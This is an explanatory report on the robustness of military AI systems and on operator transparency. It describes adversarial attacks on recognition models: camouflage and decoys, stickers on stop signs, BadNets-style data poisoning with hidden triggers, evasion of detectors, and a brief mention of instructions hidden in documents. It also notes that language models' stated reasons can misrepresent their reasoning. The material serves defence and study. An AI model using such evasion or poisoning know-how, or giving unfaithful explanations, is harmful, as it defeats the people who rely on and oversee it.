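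According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded there, short of its target. If this is right, the recognition software may have worked perfectly, and testing that software alone would not have revealed the weakness. The drone had no antenna, so nobody could have called it off. The account comes from Ukrainian officials and experts who examined wreckage. It does not establish what the Russian operators intended, so it is unclear whether the deaths count as an unintended engagement.

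### Uncrewed boats

American trials of drone boats have put the people working beside them at risk. In a Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix its software, another hit it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, reported that a few weeks earlier a different drone boat had suddenly accelerated while being towed, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical care.

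A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other companies. No enemy was present. The fault lay partly in how the components exchanged information, so each component may have passed its own tests.

Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled*, a blog post quoting another outlet, gives what appears to be a fuller account of the towing accident. The crew was meant to leave the autonomy software off until the boats were well out to sea, but on one boat it had somehow come on. The software had a rule to stay 80 metres away from every other object, which prevents collisions on open water. A towing boat would normally be much closer than that, so the drone boat sped away from it with the towline attached, causing the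 accident. A rule written by engineers can therefore fail outside its intended conditions, just as a learned model can.

Automatically idling a drone boat that doesn't follow its instructions is a sensible precaution, but it isn't always safe, because an idle boat can drift. In May 2025, more than a dozen Navy drone boats running Anduril's software automatically went idle for this reason, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Daily Upside. The July collision began with a boat that had stalled.

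Safety crews aboard the larger Overlord vessels disabled them 13 times during trials in the Pacific, according to Defense Daily's *Navy Unmanned Official Optimistic On USV Testing and Improvements To Fix Autonomy*. The count doesn't give a failure rate without the number of hours at sea, but it shows that the trials depended on having a crew on board, which a vessel in service may not have.

The Navy has continued to deploy and buy uncrewed vessels since the 2025 accidents. The GARC, the BlackSea boat type involved in those accidents, has taken part in its first live-fire training exercise (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*). Seven companies began sea trials of uncrewed vessels in the summer of 2026 (The Maritime Executive, 2026, *Prototype Warfare*), and by late September the Navy had ordered 30 medium-sized ones (Trevithick,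 2026, *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships*). The order shows that the Navy wants the vessels, but sailors would learn more about their reliability from a published comparison of failures per hour in 2025 and 2026.

### Paint, tyres and heated decoys

Enemies can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. In the spring of 2026, Russian military trucks appeared with bold white stripes, and soon afterwards with a swirling pattern. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that the paint makes the trucks look unlike the pictures used to train a recognition model. A person still recognizes the trucks at once, but the model has to be retrained on thousands of images of striped trucks, after which, Humphreys said, "the paint scheme could be changed".

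How well the paint works is unknown. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, points out that a striped truck is easier for a human to spot, so the paint makes sense only where few Ukrainians are watching, whether in person or through a camera. Developers could also train a drone to detect the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government technology programme, told RFE/RL that Ukraine keeps adapting to new camouflage but gave no details.

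In 2023, Russia laid old tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane under the tyres. This is the most authoritative public statement that such a cheap method works against this software, though she gave no figures.

A more flexible model could recognise a truck in any colour, but it would also put civilians at greater risk, because each increase in tolerance for disguise brings more harmless vehicles closer to the definition of a target. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy told RFE/RL that developers would not want a model trained on military buses to extend the category to school buses. A model that is too narrow lets the enemy's truck get away, while one that is too broad may lead the drone to attack a bus, which cannot be put right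 later. The model in a drone that hunts without an operator should therefore probably be too narrow.

Decoys cause failures by imitating the signals that a sensor is designed to detect. Many now contain heat sources that make them look like real vehicles to a thermal camera, according to UNITED24 Media's *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine*. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* describes Ukrainian teams that stay near a fake Patriot battery, move its wooden radar and launchers around, and tend it after a strike so that Russian observers believe they have hit something real. Because these decoys fool people as well as software, putting a human in charge of the decision does not remove the problem.

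### False signals, bad data and captured drones

Other attacks are harder to detect from outside. A satellite navigation receiver can detect that it has lost its position when it is jammed, but it may not detect that its position is wrong when an enemy sends it false signals. A weapon designed to abort its mission when it loses navigation would then continue.

An enemy may also poison the training data by adding or altering examples so that the finished model makes a particular mistake. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a network that read road signs normally but mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a certain small sticker on it. The network's error on ordinary test pictures hardly changed, so measuring average error would not have revealed the flaw. Poisoning is especially concerning for armies that retrain models quickly on footage from the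 front, because the enemy partly controls what appears in that footage.

Captured equipment lets an enemy study the model. Ukrainian officials said that the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was not encrypted, so experts could view its stored pictures of the terrain and its code, which showed the kinds of object the drone would attack. Russia presumably examines Ukrainian drones in the same way. Worst-case error is the error under the most damaging change an attacker can find, and someone with a working copy of the model has time to search for it. Developers of cheap attack drones should therefore assume that the enemy will soon have one, because many fail to explode.

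### What physical tests have measured

In the best-known physical test, reported in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) used full knowledge of a neural network to design black and white stickers that would make it misclassify a real stop sign. The network classified the sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every picture from a set of stationary tests at different distances and angles, and in about 85 percent of the frames they checked from video filmed in a moving car.

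The experiment showed that an attack can survive changes in distance, angle and light, which some researchers had doubted. But it was easier than attacking a weapon. The researchers cropped each picture to the sign, so the network did not have to find it in a busy scene. They had one known model to fool and as much time as they needed. Someone painting a truck to fool a weapon may face several unknown models at once, with different cameras viewing the truck from above and through haze.

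DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, used the stop sign as an example when it announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, or GARD. Existing defences protected models only against specific attacks that their designers had defined in advance, and the agency wanted defences that would hold more broadly. The programme's testbed, Armory, lets researchers try a defence against known attacks and then change the scenario. DARPA (2021) lists the kinds of attack that the accompanying software library covers:

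- evasion, which alters what the model sees while it is in use
- poisoning, which corrupts its training data
- extraction, which copies the model by studying its answers
- inference, which uses those answers to learn about the data behind it.

DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* (GARD) includes a dataset called APRICOT, which contains photographs of printed patches designed to mislead recognition software. The agency has since handed defensive tools from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. GARD's lasting contribution is mostly a better way of comparing defences. A shared testbed makes it harder for developers to claim that a defence works after testing it only against a weak attack, but it can't include attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

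DARPA's newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), deals with whole systems in realistic conditions. In a document of the same name, the agency notes that researchers have mostly tested attacks in settings far more controlled than a battlefield, and concludes that the operational risks "remain largely unknown". SABER is meant to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. According to DARPA, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian has said that the least explored danger is an enemy who combines several methods of attack.

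DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes trials with a ground vehicle that has colour cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and a drone that has colour and thermal cameras. The red team has to consider effects on more than one sensor. It will also receive different amounts of information about the systems, to test how much an attacker's inside knowledge matters. This would help show how much an army loses when the enemy captures a drone. SABER does not appear to have published any results yet.

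DARPA's statement that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings refers only to attacks that researchers compute against a particular model. The methods used in Ukraine, such as the tyres and the striped trucks, are cruder and need no computing. An army should find out how its drones handle simple measures like white paint before it prepares for the most sophisticated attacks.

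### Better training

The simplest defence is to train on more varied data. Developers collect or generate pictures with more angles, weather, sensors and disguises, so that fewer conditions are unfamiliar to the model in use. This probably does more than any other measure against ordinary distribution shift, and it would have been the natural remedy for the Air Force program. The drawback is the work of collecting and labelling the pictures. Newdick notes that developers can train models rapidly on simulated scenes, but Moore warns that programmers could put enormous effort into one disguise and gain very little once the next one appears.

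Adversarial training prepares a model for deliberate changes to its input. For each training picture, a program searches for the most damaging change in D, and the model then learns from the altered picture. In effect, developers adjust the model to minimize its worst-case error. In the work by Madry and colleagues, each search took seven steps, so training required roughly eight times as much computation.

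| Network | Error on ordinary photographs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.8% | 96.5% |
| Adversarial training | 12.7% | 54.2% |

The protected network makes 7.9 percentage points more errors on ordinary photographs and 42.3 points fewer on attacked ones. If q is the share of photographs that an enemy has altered, the two networks make equally many errors when

7.9 × (1 − q) = 42.3 × q,

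which gives q ≈ 16 percent. Below that share, adversarial training produces more errors in total than it prevents. The sum treats every error as equally harmful, and a navy might accept many small mistakes to avoid one that an enemy has engineered. But it explains why a developer might reasonably decline the protection. Later work has improved the exchange. By 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues had reduced the error under the same size of attack to about 26 percent, with an error of about 6 percent on ordinary photographs, using far more data and computing power.

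The choice of D is again the limit, because a network trained to withstand faint changes in brightness has not been trained to withstand stripes. Programs that read text need different defences, because an attacker can hide instructions in a document.

### Guarantees for small changes

Adversarial training leaves open whether a cleverer attack exists. A certified bound closes that question for a limited set of changes, by proving that none of them can alter the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of a picture, let the model label each copy and take the most common label. If a large majority of the copies agree, a small change to the original picture can't overturn the vote. In its simplest form the guaranteed distance is

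R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the strength of the noise, p is the share of copies that agree and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 84 percent, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1, so R is about 0.5. Because p comes from a sample, the guarantee carries a small, stated chance of being wrong.

On a standard set of photographs in a thousand categories, the method correctly labelled 49 percent with a guarantee that no change up to a distance of 0.5 would alter the label. That distance is very small. In a typical input picture with about 150,000 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 spread evenly shifts each value by about a third of one step on a 255-step scale. To certify a picture, the researchers also labelled 100,000 noisy copies of it, which is impractical on a small drone in its final dive. Certified bounds may be useful for software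 that analyses images at a headquarters, where an enemy might tamper with files, but they don't cover physical changes as large as a net over a truck.

### More than one sensor

A second type of sensor, like the second check on a Patriot alarm, helps only if it fails for different reasons from the first. Newdick points out that paint that confuses an ordinary camera may have little effect on an infrared one, especially at longer wavelengths. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) adds that the result depends on how the two kinds of camera work together and on whether the paint also reduces the truck's heat.

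How the system combines the sensors matters as much as having them. Suppose that a camera misses 10 percent of real targets and raises a false alarm on 2 percent of harmless objects, and that a thermal sensor misses 20 percent and raises a false alarm on 5 percent. If their errors are independent, the two possible rules give these results:

| Rule | Real targets missed | False alarms on harmless objects |
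|---|---|---|
| Attack only if both sensors agree | 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 = 28% | 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% |
| Attack if either sensor reports a target | 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% | 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 7% |

No rule improves both columns over the camera alone. The first rule is safer for bystanders and friendly forces, and the second is harder to hide from. But a decoy with the right shape and a heater inside fools both sensors. The extra sensor also adds weight, power use and cost, which matter a lot on a drone like the Hornet, reportedly priced at $6,000.

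### Recognising the unfamiliar, and what to do next

A system can also check whether an input resembles its training data, and decline to label it if it doesn't. Some methods use the model's confidence, while others measure how far the input lies from known examples. But these checks produce false warnings. A hypothetical detector might flag 80 percent of striped trucks and 5 percent of ordinary vehicles. Among 20 striped trucks and 980 ordinary vehicles, it would flag 16 striped trucks and 49 ordinary vehicles, and miss the other 4 striped trucks. An analyst with an hour could review the 65 warnings, but an operator supervising several drones might not have time, and a drone without a radio link couldn't send them to anyone for review.

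The Air Force program shows why the model's own confidence is a poor basis for this check. A rule to call for help whenever confidence fell below 80 percent would not have been triggered, even though three in four of the program's answers were wrong. Separate detectors do better against accidental shift, but a determined attacker can also target the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods for detecting altered images and evaded all of them.

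The last defence is a fallback, an action chosen in advance for when confidence drops or the link fails. A scout drone, for example, might climb to regain its signal or fly home. Fallbacks end some missions that would have succeeded, and the enemy can exploit them. If every drone turns back when it loses its link, a jammer can protect a convoy without destroying any of them. Ukrainian units accept more autonomy in the final approach largely for this reason.

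A machine's fallback behavior also has to suit the place where it will be used. A halt that is harmless on an empty test range can leave a boat in the path of the one behind it. A driverless truck that stops when it loses its signal may strand the soldiers behind it on a road under fire. People travelling with the machine need to know before departure which fallback its commander has chosen.

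## What must operators be told, and does it improve their decisions?

Once a mission begins, operators have to judge what a machine is doing and whether to follow its advice. A display can show them the machine's plan, the reasons for it and where it may be wrong. In most experiments, people who received this information made better use of correct advice. The information helped them much less in rejecting incorrect advice, and when the advice concerns a target, following incorrect advice is often the more serious mistake.

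### Three levels of information

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published a model of what a machine should show the person working with it. They called it situation awareness-based agent transparency, or SAT. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. An agent, in this model, is software or a robot that pursues a goal with some independence. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes three levels:

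- Level 1 is what the machine is doing, including its current state, goals and plans.
- Level 2 is why, including the constraints that shaped the plan.
- Level 3 is what the machine predicts, including the likely results, the chance of success and the uncertainty in those predictions.

Designers can include any level without the others, so researchers can test what each one adds.

The 2018 paper also extended the model to two-way communication, in which the machine receives the person's goals, reasons and predictions, and both have information about which tasks belong to whom. Suppose a route planner avoids a village because of an old report of mines, but the operator has a newer report that the road is clear. Level 2 information shows the operator that the mine report is the reason for the route, and a two-way interface lets the operator remove that constraint.

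Less evidence supports two-way transparency. Holder, Huang and colleagues note in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* that far fewer studies have examined how information should pass from users to the machine.

### A display for a detour

The invented display below applies the model to a driverless truck at the head of a supply convoy. The truck's software proposes leaving the planned road, and a sergeant in the vehicle behind has to decide whether to accept the change.

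| Part of the display | What the sergeant reads |
|---|---|
| Level 1: state and plan | Driving automatically. Proposed change: take the ridge road at the next junction. You decide. Without an answer, the truck will stop before the junction. |
| Level 2: reasons | A scout drone photographed a fallen tree across the valley road. The truck cannot cross it. |
| Level 3: predictions and uncertainty | The ridge road adds 14 minutes and leaves fuel for another 60 km. The tree is probably still there (80%). The photograph is 50 minutes old, so someone may have cleared the road since. |
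| Sergeant's input | Accept the detour, keep to the valley road, or mark the tree as cleared and request a new plan. |

If the sergeant has just heard on the radio that engineers removed the tree, he or she can see from the second row that the detour is no longer needed. If the display showed only "take the ridge road", the sergeant would have no reason to connect the radio message with the route.

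The table has far too much text for someone under fire to read. A practical version might show the proposed change and the deadline in large letters, with a few words of explanation, and show the rest after one tap.

### Status and handovers

Level 1 information reportedly failed in the second Patriot shootdown, even though it seems too basic to need testing. Holder and colleagues advise designers to take particular care with handovers of control between person and machine. Both need a signal that the handover is happening, and the person needs enough warning and background to take over.

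Status alone gives operators only a limited understanding of a machine. Selkowitz and colleagues tested this in 2017 with a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Each participant watched for threats while using four versions of the robot's display. The first showed only basic status, and the others successively added reasons, predictions and uncertainty. Participants understood the robot's reasoning and anticipated its actions better when the display included predictions than when it stopped at reasons. Their workload did not rise measurably. Adding uncertainty brought no further benefit in this task.

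### Reasons for a recommendation

The Army Research Laboratory has tested a situation much like the detour. In the experiments, software called RoboLeader suggested route changes to people guiding a simulated convoy while doing several other tasks. One version of its messages gave only the suggestion, and another added a reason, such as dense fog ahead. The most detailed version also gave the age of the information, such as one hour.

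When participants knew little about the alternative route, the short reason improved their choices and made them less likely to accept suggestions uncritically. Adding the age cancelled the benefit, and performance fell to about the same level as without reasons. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* suggests the age was ambiguous because participants had to work out for themselves whether hour-old fog still mattered. The detour display spells out what the age implies to avoid this ambiguity, but this remedy is untested.

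Participants also reported more trust in the two display versions that produced worse decisions, so a developer who measured only trust would have chosen one of them.

In a second experiment, participants could see information about both routes. The reasons no longer helped overall, and they hurt the performance of people who had scored high on a complacency questionnaire. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, sum up the RoboLeader results by recommending brief explanations and warning against superfluous detail.

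RoboLeader's reasons were easy to write because the researchers had scripted them. A neural network that labels a vehicle as a tank has no such list of reasons to display. DARPA announced a programme called Explainable AI in 2016 to address this problem. Researchers in this field have developed several kinds of explanation:

- A heat map marks the parts of a picture that most influenced the label.
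- An explanation by example shows the training pictures that the model treats as most similar.
- A counterfactual identifies a change that would have altered the answer, such as removing the gun barrel.

David Gunning and colleagues reviewed the programme in 2021 and reported that users preferred systems that gave explanations. But explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They were most useful when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. This is encouraging for military use, provided the operator has time to study the explanation.

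An explanation can also misrepresent the model. Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps in 2018 by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned. Some methods still produced nearly the same maps. An analyst who saw such a map highlight a gun barrel might conclude that the network had recognised the barrel, but the map would have looked similar if the network had learned nothing. Language models can write fluent reasons for their answers, but those reasons may also misrepresent how the model reached the answer.

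Operators can also receive explanations before a mission. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), 72 students steered a simulated ship with a collision-avoidance aid that gave the correct direction 87.5 percent of the time. The researchers told them beforehand that the aid considered safety, efficiency and the navigation rules. These students followed the aid's advice more often and steered more safely than participants in an earlier experiment, who had followed a similar aid 71 percent of the time.

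The earlier aid did not take the navigation rules into account, which weakens the comparison. Participants may have followed the new aid more because its advice agreed with rules they had just learned. Even so, a briefing takes up none of the operator's time in an emergency, which makes it attractive for weapons that leave only seconds to decide.

### Confidence figures

A confidence figure is useful only if it is calibrated, which means that advice labelled 90 percent confident is right about 90 percent of the time. Engineers measure the error by sorting a model's answers into groups with similar confidence:

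calibration error = sum over groups of (n ÷ N) × |c − a|

Here n is the number of answers in a group, N is the total, c is the group's average confidence and a is the share of its answers that were right. On unfamiliar images, the Air Force's experimental missile finder was about 90 percent confident and right about 25 percent of the time, so its calibration error was about 65 percentage points.

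Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern neural networks tended to be overconfident, and that developers could remove much of the error by dividing a network's scores by a single number chosen on separate data. The correction depends on that data resembling the data the network receives in use. Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that confidence matched accuracy less closely as test data moved further from the training data. Confidence figures are therefore least dependable in unfamiliar conditions, where operators most need them.

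Well-calibrated figures may not help much either. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested them on 131 students in Western Australia. In each of 200 missions, participants had up to 25 seconds to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles, weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily each could be detected. Software recommended one of the two and was right 75 percent of the time. About half of the participants also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers told them that these labels meant it was right 90 and 60 percent of the time, respectively, which was exactly accurate.

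The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, decision time or workload. Participants did use them, but the effects offset each other:

| Label | Correct advice accepted | Incorrect advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 91% | 64% |
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% |

Of every 50 "highly confident" recommendations, 45 were right and 5 were wrong. Participants therefore made the right choice in about 0.91 × 45 + 0.64 × 5 ≈ 44 cases, or 88 percent, slightly below the 90 percent they would have scored by accepting all 50. Of every 50 "somewhat confident" recommendations, 30 were right. The same calculation gives about 41 right choices, or 82 percent, compared with 60 percent for accepting all of them.

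Checking the advice therefore helped a lot when confidence was low but was slightly counterproductive when it was high. An operator choosing a supply vehicle could reasonably accept every highly confident recommendation and check only the others. Doing the same with a weapon would be dangerous, because the operator would accept all five confident errors, about three of which these students caught.

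In their second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues also found no benefit from showing confidence figures beside the collision aid's advice. McGuirl and Sarter, however, found that pilots who saw a continually updated graph of a system's confidence in its advice about icing were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But many who saw the graph made it a rule to reject low-confidence advice, even though some of it was correct.

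### Notices that a case is unfamiliar

A detector of unfamiliar inputs can warn the operator, but the pilots' behaviour suggests that if the display shows only "unfamiliar", operators may take this to mean "wrong" and reject good advice, or see it so often that they ignore it.

A better notice would probably name the unfamiliar feature and something the operator can check. It might read "few training images of vehicles under netting; compare the thermal picture". To write this, developers have to know what was in the training data. Holder and colleagues suggest telling users how varied and recent that data is, for instance in the notes that accompany a software update. They also recommend letting users see the system fail during training, before it fails on operations. Trainers from the manufacturer often use data chosen to make the product look good instead.

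### Using good advice and catching bad advice

In the main experiments on the Army's model, students managed several uncrewed vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), software recommended a first and a second plan for each mission. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and the first plan was wrong in three of every eight. They were best both at accepting correct recommendations and at rejecting incorrect ones when the display showed all three levels of information. They took no longer and reported no more workload.

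Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with a slightly different display that separated uncertainty from the other predictions. Performance was again best with the most information, and workload did not rise, but decisions took longer. In a 2014 study by Helldin and colleagues, people classified more targets correctly when their software displayed its uncertainty, but they took longer to decide and their workload rose.

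The later Australian experiments found a benefit that was less even across correct and incorrect advice. In the 2024 study by Tatasciore and colleagues, the basic display showed how the software weighed the importance of speed, fuel and concealment. The fuller display also showed how it had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had included. Among participants who saw no confidence labels, the fuller display raised the share of correct advice they accepted from 85 to 91 percent, but the share of incorrect advice they rejected barely changed, from 72 to 73 percent. With the fuller display, these participants also decided about a second faster and reported slightly less workload.

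At those rates, participants would make about 82 right choices in 100 missions with the basic display and 86 or 87 with the fuller one. In 20 practice missions without any software, the same participants had chosen correctly 84 percent of the time. Practice missions are an imperfect comparison, but the basic display doesn't seem to have made people more accurate than they were alone, though it did make them about two seconds faster.

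*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, in which participants chose how much detail to see. This option could reduce screen clutter if people asked for details when they needed them. Participants requested the fuller display on 39 percent of missions in the first experiment and 43 percent in the second. They requested it more often for missions they thought were difficult, but barely more often when a mistake would cost them more money. About a fifth never requested it. Having the choice did not make participants more accurate than a fixed display did.

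The 2025 experiments also did not reproduce the earlier improvement in people's overall ability to tell correct from incorrect advice, so the researchers pooled six of their group's experiments, including these two. The table compares the main results for fuller displays.

| Experiment | Accepting correct advice | Rejecting incorrect advice | Decision time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues, 2016 | Better | Better | No longer | No higher |
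| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024 | Better | No change | Shorter | Lower |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, first experiment | Better | No clear change | No clear change | Not compared |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, second experiment | Better | No clear change | Shorter | No clear change |
| Six Australian experiments pooled | Better | No clear change | Shorter | Lower |

The pooled analysis also found that fuller displays made people more inclined to agree with the software. This partly explains the pattern, because a person who agrees more often will accept more correct advice without examining it any better. The improvement was still real, since people accepted more correct advice without accepting noticeably more errors.

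Different error rates may be one reason for the conflict with Mercado's result. The software was wrong in 37.5 percent of Mercado's missions, compared with 20 to 25 percent in the three Australian experiments listed separately. People who often see errors have more reason to study the display. Another experiment from the Australian group, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, supports this explanation. Tatasciore and colleagues report that fuller information helped participants reject incorrect advice when they knew the software was less reliable, but not when they knew it was more reliable. If this holds in the field, transparency will help crews least in catching errors by the systems they have learned to rely on.

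Removing the recommendation might help. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* that most studies provide extra information together with a recommendation, and that the recommendation may encourage agreement. A targeting program could show an analyst the evidence about each vehicle and let the analyst rank the vehicles. This would be slower and would not suit a missile battery.

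### Reviews that disagree

Reviews of the wider research differ on whether transparency improves performance. According to Pharmer and colleagues, a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies) by Sargent and colleagues found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. It also found that people depended more on the automation. But Rajabiyazdi could not conclude from a meta-analysis of ten studies that transparency improves performance on average.

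The second result does not show that transparency is useless, because ten studies with varied results can leave an average too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The studies also differ widely in what they ask people to do. In the systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, only six studies, or 35 percent, had participants respond to a machine's proposals, as Mercado's did. One team's fuller display may also contain less information than another's basic one.

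Transparency has also failed to help in some studies. In a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues, greater transparency made participants worse at telling correct from incorrect advice. A military therefore can't assume that a display will help just because it follows the SAT model. It has to test the display with the people who will use it, and count the errors they catch separately from the correct advice they accept.

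### Who follows a machine's wrong advice?

The person reading the display matters as well. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an aircraft-recognition task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was right.

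As people's knowledge and experience of AI increased, they became more likely to change an answer after AI advice, then less likely. The estimated probability was 20 percent for those with the least knowledge and experience, peaked at 25 percent, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. By this account, a short introduction to AI could make a soldier more likely to rely on it too much.

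The curve is suggestive, but it measures changed answers rather than mistakes, and changing an answer is right when the advice is right. The upper end of the curve is also based on few people, since three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a background scale from 0 to 1.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds where the AI was wrong, the cadets had an estimated 8 percent probability of switching to its answer, and the civilians 18 percent. These estimates adjust for age, sex, AI background, attitudes to AI and practice scores.

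The cadets also responded more to information about the adviser's testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' behaviour was sensible, but in this experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other.

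Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but acknowledge that the study cannot prove it. The cadets were already much better at the task, correctly identifying 77 percent of the practice aircraft, while the civilians identified 52 percent, barely better than guessing. People who can recognise an aircraft need less advice. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this effect, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The civilians also answered in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the cadets in 2025.

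The study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice at about the same rate, 44 percent for cadets and 45 percent for civilians. These figures may be unreliable because they seem to include people who kept an answer that the AI had agreed with, which is not a rejection of its advice. The figures are supposed to cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the civilian total of 1,592 rounds is close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice (702 × 5 × 0.45 ≈ 1,580), and the same is true of the cadets' total.

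### What soldiers ask for

In *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Army researchers Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 130 soldiers, most of them American, online and after field exercises between December 2023 and September 2024. Opinions on lethal autonomous weapons ranged from never using them to letting AI identify and engage targets. Respondents were generally more comfortable with AI for surveillance and target detection.

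Many of the requests fit the SAT model. Soldiers wanted a weapon to show its status, its conclusions and how it reached them, especially how it told friend from foe. They also wanted information that no display can generate during an engagement, such as the weapon's safe ranges and its success and failure rates in similar missions. Those making command decisions wanted to try the weapon in many adverse conditions, or to hear from soldiers who had, and they wanted test results from people with no stake in the outcome. An emergency stop was another common requirement.

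The survey asked how confident an AI would have to be before a soldier acted on its output. Average answers fell between 70 and 80 percent. In written comments, however, some respondents demanded at least 90 percent accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted no chance of friendly fire. These standards are hard to reconcile, because a calibrated system that reports 75 percent confidence that a vehicle is hostile will be wrong about one such vehicle in four.

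Some of the gap may come from the questions, which covered several stages from detecting a target to attacking it. A soldier might reasonably accept 70 percent confidence as enough to take a closer look. Only 22 people answered the main questionnaire on confidence, and 10 answered a related pilot version, so the averages are a poor basis for setting a threshold. But they suggest that crews need training in what a confidence figure means before they see one on a weapon's screen.

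### From students to crews under fire

Most of this evidence comes from students at computers, and some of the differences between them and trained crews favour the crews. In the second 2025 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the fuller display made no difference for participants who used it in their first 50 missions, but it made those who used it in their last 50 faster and better at telling correct advice from incorrect. People apparently need practice before they can use a detailed display, and a crew that trains for months should get far more than a student does in two and a half hours.

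The stakes are also higher, which could make crews check more carefully, but the evidence is mixed. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, found that participants checked the software's advice more, and rejected more of its errors, when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. The first of the 2025 experiments used the same incentive and found no effect on accuracy. Participants in both risked only a few dollars, so the results are weak evidence of how crews would behave when they could be hit by a missile.

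The Australian group's work suggests that transparency does not offset the harm that severe time pressure or extra tasks do to people's decisions. Air-defence crews usually face both, and the flight-simulator study of automation bias suggests that experience may not protect them.

Errors are also much rarer in a good military system than in these experiments. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and operators accept and reject advice at the rates in the 2024 experiment. With the fuller display, they would accept about 59 more of the correct recommendations. They would catch 7.3 errors instead of 7.2, so about three would still get through. This estimate is optimistic, because people tend to check less when errors are rare.

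The hardest difference to overcome is that students could find the software's mistakes on the screen. When the program overlooked rain, for example, the map still showed the rain symbol, so a careful participant could see that the program's calculation had left it out. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no second source like this to check. A display of the software's reasons for classifying the jet as a missile could have misled them even though it would have been accurate.

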